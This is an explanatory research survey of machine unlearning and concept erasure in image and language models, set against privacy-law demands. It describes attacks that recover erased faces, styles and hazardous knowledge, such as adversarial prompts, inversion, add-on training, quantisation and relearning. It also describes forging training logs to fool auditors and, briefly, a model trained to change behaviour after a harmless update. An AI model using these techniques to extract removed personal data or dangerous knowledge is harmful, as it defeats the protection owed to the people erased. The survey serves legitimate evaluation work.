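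None of this work certifies removal from the full weights of a large generative model. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) explains that measuring how close unlearning comes to retraining is impractical at this scale, so researchers rely on indirect tests. A common one is membership inference. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers of these tests aim to identify a few members with very few false alarms. A test that does this well may be bad at confirming that someone is absent. Using a different measure, which they developed, Wang, Li and colleagues found that approximate methods worked better for some groups of data than for others, and that a later removal could disturb an earlier one.

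Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues avoid the difficulty by allowing a removed record to keep influencing the model, but only through a protected version of that record. They first train a model on data protected with differential privacy or a form of k-anonymity, and save a copy. They then fine-tune the model on the original data to make it more accurate. When someone asks for removal, they return to the saved copy and fine-tune it again without that person's record. They argue that this satisfies the right to erasure because anonymised data is no longer personal, a step the EDPB has not endorsed. Their experiments used tables and images. Unedited web text would be at least as hard to protect with k-anonymity as the Netflix ratings.

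### Why the weights can't prove which data was used

Suppose the company behind the chatbot says it retrained the model without the caretaker's page, and gives an inspector the new weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an inspector can't confirm such a claim from the weights alone, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

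This is possible because each training step uses the average effect of a batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular example, they drew many alternative batches from the rest of the data and kept the one that produced the most similar weights. With large batches, the distance between the two sets of weights was about 0.000001. It stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew the batches from only 1,000 of the other examples.

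A dishonest company could use this trick to forge its training log by replacing every batch that contained the caretaker's page with one that didn't, while leaving the weights untouched. An inspector who repeated the steps in the log would get nearly the same weights each time and might accept the differences as rounding errors. The experiment shows that a plausible log doesn't prove the model was trained without the page, though Thudi and colleagues tested only individual steps on a small model and accept that a stricter inspection might catch their forgeries.

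Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that a developer can prove it only by letting someone audit the procedure. They also make the stronger claim that approximate unlearning is badly defined because a developer could satisfy it by doing nothing. This seems to go too far for certified removal, which compares unlearning with a specified way of retraining that would not include hand-picked batches. They are right that an auditor would still have to confirm that the developer followed the specified procedure.

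### Reading a concept from internal representations

Each layer of a language model turns a passage into a list of numbers, which researchers call a representation. They can train a small classifier to predict from these numbers, for example, whether the passage describes a man or a woman. If no classifier can do this, one might say that the model's representations no longer contain information about gender.

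*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that achieves this for linear classifiers. These use only a weighted sum of the numbers, so they rely on differences between the averages of the two groups. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For a representation x, the formula is

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

W rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The paper proves that if the averages are equal, no linear classifier trained in the usual way can do better than giving the same answer every time, and that if they differ, some linear classifier can.

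The researchers tested LEACE on short biographies processed by BERT, an older language model from Google. Linear classifiers could no longer detect gender better than chance, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier had recognised men's and women's jobs at different rates, and this gap shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the altered representations, the gap grew to 0.158. One possible reason is that the average representations of men and women can match overall but still differ within a profession, such as nursing.

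A more flexible classifier may still find the concept. Suppose each representation has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, which always match in passages about women and always differ in passages about men. If each number also averages zero within both groups, LEACE has nothing to change. But a program that multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for every passage about women and −1 for every passage about men.

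*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even a weighted sum can reveal something about a person's group, because two groups with equal averages may not be equally likely to score high or low. Suppose three quarters of women score −1 and the rest score 3, while every man scores 0. Both averages are zero, but anyone with a negative score is a woman. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes at most one direction from a representation that may have hundreds or thousands.

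According to the LEACE paper, blocking every nonlinear classifier would probably damage the representation unless the developer knew in detail how the data were generated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the problem as largely open. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a method that guarantees perfect erasure, but the developer has to know the distribution of the representations, which is difficult to estimate from limited data. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method against nonlinear classifiers and measures how much usefulness the representations lose. Representations from more capable models lost less.

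This definition has a more basic problem for someone who wants to be removed from a model. A representation reflects both the text the model is processing and what it learned in training. If a user types in the caretaker's biography, a classifier may detect her illness in the representation even if her name never appeared in the training data. LEACE also alters the representations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the alteration.

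### A model that can't produce the concept

Most people who hear that an actor is "no longer in" an image model will assume that the model can't draw him. Most unlearning methods for generative models aim at something like this, either by training the model further to steer it away from unwanted content or by adding filters around it.

This is suppression, and the central argument of Bogen and colleagues is that it is a different goal from removal and that neither guarantees the other. Output filters and CommonCanvas's Mickey Mouse are examples. Suppression can require the developer to keep what it wants to hide, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him.

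Which goal matters depends on the complaint. Someone who never consented to the use of their data may want it out of the training set, whatever the model produces. Someone whose illness a chatbot keeps mentioning may care only about what it says. Bogen and colleagues compare suppression to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information.

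Proving that a model can't produce something is difficult because users can write an unlimited number of prompts. A language model also typically gives every token some probability, however small, so strictly speaking it can produce any text. In practice, "can't" has to mean "is very unlikely to". If a developer tries 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and the actor never appears, it can be 95% confident that he would appear in fewer than 0.1% of similar attempts. In a million attempts, he could still appear nearly a thousand times. The estimate also doesn't apply to users who choose their prompts to get his face.

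Retraining equivalence has no definite meaning for a concept until someone chooses a forget set, the examples to be deleted, because no finite list of examples defines a concept. Two reasonable choices can lead to different models. In the Spider-Man example from Bogen and colleagues, a cautious developer could delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, but the model would lose far more than Spider-Man. Marino and colleagues add that a fact or concept may have no explicit form in either the data or the model.

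A model can also recombine what it has kept. A model that has never seen a picture of a green violin can probably draw one if it has learned about violins and the colour green. Users can also supply missing pieces, for example by describing a face or a style in the prompt. Bogen and colleagues cite other researchers who call this "ununlearning", because the prompt restores knowledge the developer removed.

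Some proofs avoid these difficulties by defining the concept very narrowly. *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) gives a condition under which an image model has "perfectly erased" a word. The developer changes the model so that the word, say the actor's name, has the same effect as a neutral word such as "object". Any prompt containing the name then gives the pictures that the original model would have given with "object" in its place. The proof does not cover prompts that identify the actor without naming him, such as a description of his face or a request for the star of a particular film.

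### The caretaker, the actor and the painter

The caretaker can point to the page she wants removed, so retraining equivalence suits her best. If the company finds every copy and retrains without them, it can truthfully say that the page has no influence on the new model. The new model could still produce a correct statement about her arthritis by chance. LEACE would be of little use to her because it needs many labelled examples of two groups, such as passages about people with and without arthritis, and she wants to remove one fact about one person. With enough passages about her, the company could make it harder for a linear classifier to detect that a text concerns her, but that wouldn't show that the fact had been removed from the model.

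The actor's forget set is less certain. It would include the captioned photographs, but the developer would also have to look for him in film posters, crowd scenes and pictures without his name. The developer could then retrain the model and list exactly which pictures it left out. If it altered the existing weights instead, none of the current guarantees for deep networks would cover a model of that size. People will take the public statement that he is "no longer in" the model to mean that nobody can extract his face from the weights, and neither approach can prove that.

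The developer could meet the strictest definition and still disappoint the painter. Retraining without her paintings removes their direct influence, but the new model may learn her style from the imitations. To delete those too, the developer would have to decide which pictures are close enough to hers to count, and some of the imitators may want their work to stay in. The developer could train a classifier to recognise her style and use LEACE against it, or use the classifier to check the model's pictures. Both would depend on the same decision about what belongs to her style, and critics could reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

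## What can be recovered from image models after a concept is erased

No current proof covers the full weights of a large image model, so a developer who says the actor is gone has to rely on experiments. Researchers typically erase a concept, try to bring it back, and count how often a classifier recognises it in the resulting pictures. Most use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that anyone can download.

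### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers and mixes in random noise:

noisy grid = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost intact when a is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when a is close to 0. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy grid and the picture's caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise gradually, often in 50 steps. A decoder then turns the finished grid into a full-size picture.

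The prompt steers this process. A text encoder converts the words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the network's cross-attention layers link them to parts of the picture. For "an actor on a horse", the embedding of "horse" mainly affects the area where the horse is taking shape. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference:

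prediction used = empty + 7.5 × (with prompt − empty)

A guidance scale of 7.5 is common, and a higher one makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The prediction the model makes from an empty prompt matters for erasure because it means the model can also draw without a prompt, though the user then can't use words to choose the subject.

### How developers erase a concept

The most direct method is to fine-tune the network away from the concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, reverses the sign in the formula above. It trains the network so that its prediction for the actor's name becomes

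empty − η × (with name − empty)

where both predictions on the right come from the original model and η sets the strength. Anyone who types the name now gets a picture that moves away from him. Another method from 2023, Ablating Concepts, trains the model to treat a specific phrase like a general one, so that "Van Gogh painting" has the effect of "painting".

A second approach edits the cross-attention layers, which link words to pictures. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates a change to these layers' weights without a training run. The change gives the erased name the effect of a different word, while keeping the effects of a chosen set of words steady.

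By 2024, several teams had shown that both approaches fail against adversarial prompts. These are strings of words, often meaningless to a reader, that a search program finds and that make the model produce the erased concept again. Defenders responded by adding a similar search to the erasure process. AdvUnlearn and Receler (both 2024) and STEREO (2025) repeatedly search for an embedding that revives the concept, then train the model against it.

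The search takes a lot of computing. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that searches using less computing produce embeddings that represent the concept less accurately, which leaves more of it to recover. Their method guides the search with the text encoder's information about word meanings, and erases a concept in four minutes. But it trains only the text encoder and leaves the image-generating network's weights unchanged, so a developer who used it could not truthfully claim to have removed the actor's face from the weights.

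### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

If an erased model responds to a request for the actor with a pleasant picture of somebody else, it may have lost the ability to draw him, or it may still have that ability but no longer use it when given his name. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first possibility destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. The picture alone can't show which has happened, because diffusion models also produce pleasant pictures from random letters.

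To tell them apart, they erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then applied four kinds of probe:

- **Searching for an input.** A program looks for a prompt or an embedding that brings the concept back.
- **Giving visual context.** The model receives a picture with a hole in it, or one that the original model has begun to draw, and has to finish it.
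- **Adding noise.** Extra noise after each step makes the drawing process wander. The tester repeats this several times and keeps the picture closest to the concept.
- **Tracing the change.** The tester looks at what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

Every probe requires the tester to run the model on their own computer, and the probe that uses partly generated pictures also requires the original, unerased model. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts that should have survived. "Task vector" means training the model to draw the concept better, then subtracting the resulting weight changes from the original weights. "Gradient ascent" means training the model to draw the concept worse.

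| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Picture begun by the original | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE, a repeated form of UCE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD, main network | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
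| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look good on ordinary prompts, where the best and worst are less than five percentage points apart, but the gap grows to about 70 points with a learned embedding. Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and ESD mostly steer the model away from the concept, while gradient ascent and the task vector come closer to destroying it.

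However, the last column shows that the three methods from which a learned embedding recovered the least also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A model that generates everything worse will generate the erased concept worse too, so some of what looks like thorough removal may be general damage.

The ranking also changes with the probe. STEREO almost completely resisted added noise, but it finished a fifth of the begun pictures as the erased concept, even though the original model had done only 10 of the 50 steps. The task vector held up well against a learned embedding, yet when the researchers cut a hole in Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the model filled it in recognisably. They also found individual cases in which added noise brought a concept back from STEREO or gradient ascent after a search with the same prompt and the same starting noise had failed. (Their accuracy scores for filled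 holes, 62–69%, mean little, because the classifier also saw the part of the picture that the tester had supplied.)

Tracing gave weaker evidence. Gradient ascent and the task vector tended to replace a concept with the same substitute, while ESD produced varied substitutes. This fits the idea that after a concept is destroyed, generation still moves toward the same place and ends at the nearest image the model can produce. But Lu and colleagues accept that steering can also produce a consistent substitute. They observed only the pictures, not the mechanism, so "destroyed" here means that several different attempts at recovery mostly failed.

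### Embeddings and pictures as inputs

Besides typing prompts, many people who use image models teach a model a new embedding from a few photographs of, say, their own dog, so they can ask for pictures of it, or give the model a photograph to edit. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested in *M-ErasureBench* whether erased concepts return through these routes. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplane, cat and truck, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used an object detector to count how often each one reappeared.

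The editing route used inversion, which runs the drawing process backwards from a picture to find the starting noise that would lead to it. The model with the concept erased then draws from that noise. The table gives the percentage of pictures that contained the erased object. The original model scored 96.1% on ordinary prompts.

| Input | Weights the tester needs to prepare it | ESD | UCE | Receler |
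|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | None | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | Varies with the search | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding | Original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding | Erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted picture, empty prompt | Original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted picture, empty prompt | Erased model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

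Receler's training against adversarial prompts worked, since those prompts did no better against it than ordinary ones. The training helped much less when the tester could learn an embedding on the erased weights. Keeping those weights secret only partly protects the other two methods. When Weng and colleagues added slight noise to the reference pictures before learning an embedding on the original model, ESD's figure rose from 41.2% to 74.0%. The tester must still be able to feed an embedding into the erased model, which a website with only a text box doesn't allow.

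The team also proposed a repair called IRECE, which finds the part of the unfinished image where the erased object is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. In the hardest test (the last row of the table), IRECE reduced the figures to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. It is a form of suppression because it acts during image generation and does not change the model's weights.

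The figures for inverted pictures look the most alarming but are the hardest to interpret. The tester calculates the starting noise from a picture of an airplane, so an airplane in the output may have come from the model's weights or from that picture.

### Recovery without a prompt

In March 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues argued in *TINA* that tests of erasure should leave out text, because most erasure methods work on the connection between text and pictures. They inverted pictures of an erased concept with an empty prompt, using a more accurate procedure than the standard one, and the erased models generated the concept again. They took this as proof that the visual knowledge was still in the models.

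In August, largely the same team found a serious flaw in that proof. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used as a control a network with random weights, which had never been trained and so had no information about what Taylor Swift looks like. The original TINA test still "recovered" her in 88% of attempts, and Van Gogh's style in 60%. Standard inversion, the technique behind the last two rows of Weng and colleagues' table, scored 86% and 48%. A model can therefore score highly on such a test without having learned anything.

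TINA+ adds a check on the route between the picture and the noise. By the mixing formula above, if the grid has D numbers, the sum of their squares should on average be

a × (sum for the picture) + (1 − a) × D

and should therefore move steadily from the picture's value towards D as noise takes over. In the random network it collapsed instead. TINA+ penalises routes on which the sum falls far below the expected value, and with this change it recovered neither Taylor Swift nor Van Gogh from the random network in any of 50 attempts each.

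The corrected test still recovered many images of celebrities from models meant to have erased them. It required the erased model's weights and 50 example pictures of each of three celebrities, and a face detector scored the results. Against ESD, the strongest prompt searches from 2024 already succeeded 90–100% of the time. Against STEREO, all five prompt-based attacks scored 0% for all three people, while TINA+ scored 94% for Taylor Swift, 64% for Adam Lambert and 46% for Elon Musk.

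Objects gave similar results. Across eight erasure methods, TINA+ brought back churches in 90% of attempts on average, parachutes in 89%, garbage trucks in 79% and tench, a kind of fish, in 75%. Xiang and colleagues also erased parachutes from PixArt, an image model with a different architecture. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes in 50 attempts, while TINA+ produced 42.

This is much better evidence than the first version offered, but the comparison is with a random network, which can't draw any face. A working model that had never seen a particular person might still be able to rebuild their face from a photograph, because it has learned about faces in general. The fair comparison would be with a model trained without that person, which is the standard that retraining equivalence sets. Until someone makes that comparison for a face, part of the 94% could reflect this general ability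 rather than anything the model retains about Taylor Swift.

TINA+ recovers only a close copy of a picture that the tester already had. This result helps in checking a claim about the model's weights, but the copy gives a forger little they didn't already have.

### Bringing back a person by name

A more practical worry for the actor is that someone could restore the model's ability to draw him on request. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did this with Flux.1 dev, a newer downloadable model from Black Forest Labs. Flux is a rectified-flow model, a type that learns a more direct path from noise to picture. It has no separate cross-attention layers because it processes the words and the picture together.

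Some older attacks barely worked on Flux. One of them compares sentences with and without a concept to find what the concept adds to the embedding, but Flux's main text encoder represents whole sentences rather than individual words, and the comparison found unrelated words such as "leader" and "discipline". A developer who ran only that attack would have seen it fail for reasons unrelated to the erasure, and could have taken the failure as evidence that the concept was gone.

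Jiang and colleagues noticed that the erasure methods they examined on Flux all weakened the model's response to the erased words. With access to the weights, they trained a 3.57-megabyte add-on to strengthen that response again. They applied it to 50 well-known people whom they had erased with EraseAnything, drawn from a pool that included a few comic characters. A recognition program then identified them in 92.4% of pictures, compared with 91.7% for another 50 people who had not been erased.

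The faces were probably in the model's weights all along. An add-on of that size could in principle hold a face learned from the reference pictures used in training, but the recognition rate was still 88.4% when that part of the training was left out. Anyone who has the add-on can type the person's name and get new pictures in the normal time of about half a minute.

### Which defences held up in 2026

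Most defenders still concentrate on prompts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that erasure often fails because developers pick one word for a concept and leave its near-synonyms almost untouched. Their method targets the centre of the whole group of related words. It reduced the success of two leading prompt searches at recovering an erased Van Gogh style by about 24%, with little effect on other pictures. This helps a service that accepts only text, but prompt tests can't show how the model would respond to an inverted picture.

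The strongest defence against inversion is in *VisualErase* (2026) by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, who also developed the attack. They start with pictures of the concept and make an edited copy of each. For example, the copy of a Taylor Swift picture shows an invented woman's face but keeps the pose, clothes and background. They add noise to the original picture and train the model to turn it into the edited one, both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. At the same time, they train the model to keep treating the edited pictures as it did before.

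The table compares the result with STEREO on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The highest score is the best that any of seven attacks achieved. Six of the attacks are based on prompts or embeddings, and the seventh is TINA+. The last column gives FID, a standard measure that compares 30,000 generated pictures of everyday scenes with real photographs. A lower FID is better, and the original model scores 14.0.

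| Erased concept and method | Ordinary prompts | Highest score of seven attacks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, STEREO | 0% | 46% | 15.8 |
| Van Gogh, VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Taylor Swift, STEREO | 0% | 94% | 18.3 |
| Taylor Swift, VisualErase | 0% | 8% | 13.8 |

The 8% may be too high. Xiang and colleagues inspected the eight pictures in which the detector had identified Taylor Swift after three of the prompt attacks, and judged that none resembled her. Training with the empty prompt was essential. When they trained without the empty prompt, TINA+ still recovered Van Gogh in 66% of attempts.

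These are the best results so far for a named person, but they have limits. The defence trains the model on noisy pictures with an empty prompt, which is close to what TINA+ tests, so it was more likely to succeed there than against an unfamiliar attack. The seven attacks didn't include further training of the kind that worked on Flux, or the partly completed pictures and added noise that Lu and colleagues used. The paper also describes the method as redirecting the model. A model that reliably turns a noisy picture of Taylor Swift into another woman may still encode what distinguishes her, in which case the method would only be a more thorough way of steering the model away from her.

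A good FID can also hide damage to pictures of similar people. According to *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026), existing methods can preserve everyday scenes reasonably well, but erasing Barack Obama may spoil pictures of Will Smith. The paper's method pushes the representation of "Barack Obama" away from its original position while requiring it to keep at least 40% of its original similarity to a general term such as "person". The minimum is relative because concepts start at different distances from the general term. An original similarity of 0.9 gives a minimum of 0.36, and 0.4 gives 0.16.

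They measured side effects on 50 other celebrities and 50 other art styles, and balanced erasure and preservation better than the methods they compared for people, styles and fictional characters. But they tested resistance to attack only for nudity, and with only two attacks, which search for prompts or embeddings. So they have good evidence that a model can still generate other celebrities after Obama is erased, but almost none about whether Obama can be recovered. The evidence for VisualErase is stronger on recovery, which was tested demandingly, than on side effects, which were measured on everyday scenes.

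### What the actor and the painter could learn from a test

If the developer of the actor's model types the actor's name into the new version thousands of times and he never appears, people who ask for him in the ordinary way are very unlikely to get him. That might be most of what the actor cares about if the model ran only on the developer's website, behind a text box. But after STEREO erased Taylor Swift from a model, neither ordinary prompts nor five prompt attacks produced her, and TINA+ still brought her face back in 94% of attempts.

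People who download the model from which the actor was erased can learn embeddings, supply photographs and train it further, as well as write prompts. A test with ordinary prompts doesn't cover those other methods. It also doesn't measure whether the new version still draws other actors properly.

The painter has less evidence, because the experiments on style mostly use Van Gogh and a classifier trained to distinguish 129 styles in a public collection of art. She would need a classifier for her own style, which again raises the question of whether her imitators count.

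Even with a classifier, the result depends on what counts as a match. When Jiang and colleagues restored Picasso's style to a Flux model from which EraseAnything had removed it, the classifier ranked Picasso first for 14% of the pictures and in the top three for 74%.

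## What can be recovered from language models after unlearning

After unlearning, a language model may still contain information it no longer outputs, as an image model may after erasure. With text, however, researchers can invent facts that appear nowhere else and train one model on them but not another. They can then remove the facts from the first model and compare it with the second, which never had them.

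### How developers make a language model forget

Most unlearning methods train a finished model a little further on the forget set and on examples of what the model should still know. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) sorts twelve recent methods into three families.

The most direct methods use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. This can also wreck everything else the model does, so developers usually add a second term and have the program minimise

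loss on retained text − loss on the forget set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a widely used relative of this method.

Other methods train the model towards neutral answers. It may learn to reply "I don't know". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model learns to spread its probability evenly over all tokens. After "The caretaker suffers from", such a model would ideally give "arthritis" no higher a probability than "Tuesday".

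Refusals can reveal what the developer removed. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified the removed people or things with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, using only queries to the models and some of the retained data. A chatbot that refuses to discuss one caretaker can reveal that this person was removed, which is also the problem with the CNIL's list of people who exercised their rights.

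The third approach disrupts the model's internal representations. Its best-known example is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). When the model processes text on the unwanted topic, RMU pushes the representation at certain layers towards a random direction, so later layers receive little useful information. For other text, it keeps the representation close to the original.

### Invented authors

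*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the TOFU benchmark, which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, try to remove ten authors, for example, and compare the result with a model trained only on the other 190. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned their birthplaces before fine-tuning.

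WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, has no such reference model, because its facts come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Researchers instead check whether accuracy falls towards chance. Pal warns that multiple-choice scores often overstate how well unlearning worked, because they don't measure what the model writes when it answers freely.

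An unlearned model can closely match a retrained model in one test and still retain traces of the removed facts. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts and then tried to remove them. Some unlearned models closely matched the retrained one on the phrasings used in training. When asked about the same facts in new words, these models gave the removed answers probabilities about 17 times higher than the level for facts they had never learned (a difference of 2.82 on a natural-log scale).

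### Harry Potter and deleted facts

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich announced that they had made a language model unlearn Harry Potter. They estimated what the model would have written if it had never read the books, and trained it on those estimates. Deeb and Roger (2024) recount in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that other researchers soon recovered the information in several ways, including by simply changing the format of the questions.

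Another team measured the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a given passage. If a 10-token prompt produces 60 tokens of text, the ratio of output to prompt is 6, and a high ratio suggests memorisation. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the ratio for the Harry Potter material did not change after unlearning.

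Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal edited a model to delete single facts, then found traces of them in its intermediate layers and recovered some of the facts by rephrasing questions about them. Both kinds of test have since become common.

### What a user can find by asking

Someone who can only query a model can try to recover removed knowledge by varying the question. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that simply rephrasing a question, or placing five example questions before it, could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that models which appeared to forget a topic under an earlier test showed much less forgetting on a broader set of questions, and that some had not forgotten it at all.

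A user can also ask the same question repeatedly. Most tests record only the model's most probable answer, but a chatbot normally picks its words with some randomness. *Leak@k* (2025) counts a fact as leaked if it appears in any of k answers. If each answer has a 2% chance of revealing the caretaker's illness, the chance that at least one of 50 does is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

On this measure, *Leak@k* finds that almost all existing methods leak on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark built from news and books.

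A user can infer a removed fact from related facts that remain in the model, as Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. Suppose a user can no longer get the name of the caretaker's school from a model, but can still get the name of a headteacher she worked with and the school that headteacher ran. The user can combine these two facts to identify the caretaker's school.

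Someone who can only query a model may also be able to tell that the developer removed a particular text. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, trained comparison models and used them to distinguish removed examples from ones that were never in the training data. They detected up to 54% of short word sequences removed by gradient ascent, while wrongly flagging 1% of those never in the training data. They chose especially exposed targets, and argue that the usual tests on random examples hide the risk to such cases. The EDPB judges a dataset by its most identifiable person for the same reason.

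A model can pass a query test without having forgotten anything. Yang and Yeung built models that kept the facts and merely lowered the scores of the answers that were supposed to be removed. In 12 of 45 cases, this was enough to pass every query-based check they had. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues that no set of queries can guarantee how a model will behave after its next update. The researchers deliberately trained a model to behave well until one harmless update changed its behaviour. They don't claim that this happens in ordinary training, but a company that regularly updates its chatbot can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

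### Reading and compressing the weights

A tester who has the weights can look for a fact inside the model, for example by translating the representation at each layer into the words it most resembles. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tried this on models whose representations the unlearning method had altered, and it did not reveal the forgotten knowledge. Yet changing the same models' weights often restored accuracy to near its original level. A fact that doesn't show up in the internal states may therefore still be in the weights.

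*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examines how unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's weights to different kinds of text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the unlearning method RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.05% for hazardous topics, 6.04% for permitted topics in the same fields and 0.24% for general text. Even this fairly targeted method disturbed nearby knowledge almost as much as the knowledge it was meant to remove. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that these figures show where a model changed, and that a large change does not prove removal.

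Compression provides some of the clearest evidence, although nobody designed it as a test. People who run a downloaded model often round its weights to fewer possible values to save memory, which engineers call quantisation. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the distance between neighbouring values as

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N,

where N is the number of bits per weight. With weights between −1 and 1 and four bits, the step is 0.125. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.40 to 0.41, both values round to 0.375 and the change disappears. When this happens to enough weights, the compressed model is almost the same as a compressed copy of the original.

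*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes one model that, after unlearning, appeared to retain 13% of what it had known about a set of books. After the model was compressed by rounding its weights, the figure was about 89%. Rounding can't add knowledge of the books, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Some newer methods don't have this weakness. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting generally survived compression to eight and four bits.

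### Training on other facts

Fine-tuning is usually the most powerful test but also the hardest to interpret, because the training can itself teach the model the information being tested for. Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to reduce this problem.

They began with a strict definition of removal. A fact that nobody could guess, such as whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949, is gone only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance differences, if the other year had been true. If the caretaker's model met this definition, someone who examined its weights could not tell whether the biography had mentioned arthritis or asthma.

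To apply the idea, they collected facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the questions, with the correct answers, and tested it on 157 others. A model that has really lost the second group should still have to guess. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

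For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy with all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had not damaged its other knowledge much. For example, if the original would have scored 80%, the unlearned model scored at least 70%. With RMU, most of the accuracy on the years came back even when unlearning was strong enough to make the model's other knowledge collapse.

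They got a different result for random birthdays, which they had taught the model shortly beforehand. RMU still hid most of those, but the recovery rate was below 35% both for gradient ascent combined with retained data and for training on wrong answers. Guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so this is close to no recovery. Facts added in a brief final stage of training may be easier to remove. If so, TOFU makes unlearning look better than it would for the caretaker, whose page was in the main training data.

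Experiments on newer models mostly find that pretrained knowledge can be recovered after unlearning. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which RMU had cut a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five examples from outside the forget set raised it to 62.4%. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), gradient ascent reduced the accuracy of the newer Qwen3-8B from 64.8% to 38.9%, and 25 training steps brought it back to 61.0%. With the paper's proposed method, accuracy was 44.5% after 25 steps but reached 58.4% after 100.

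In 2026, Ataee and Triantafillou retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version made with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and the one made with a later variant of RMU regained 30. Several others regained almost nothing. Unlearning had barely changed some of these, so they had nothing to regain. It had damaged others, including the one made with gradient ascent, so badly that they could no longer handle ordinary text. As with image models, such damage can be mistaken for thorough removal.

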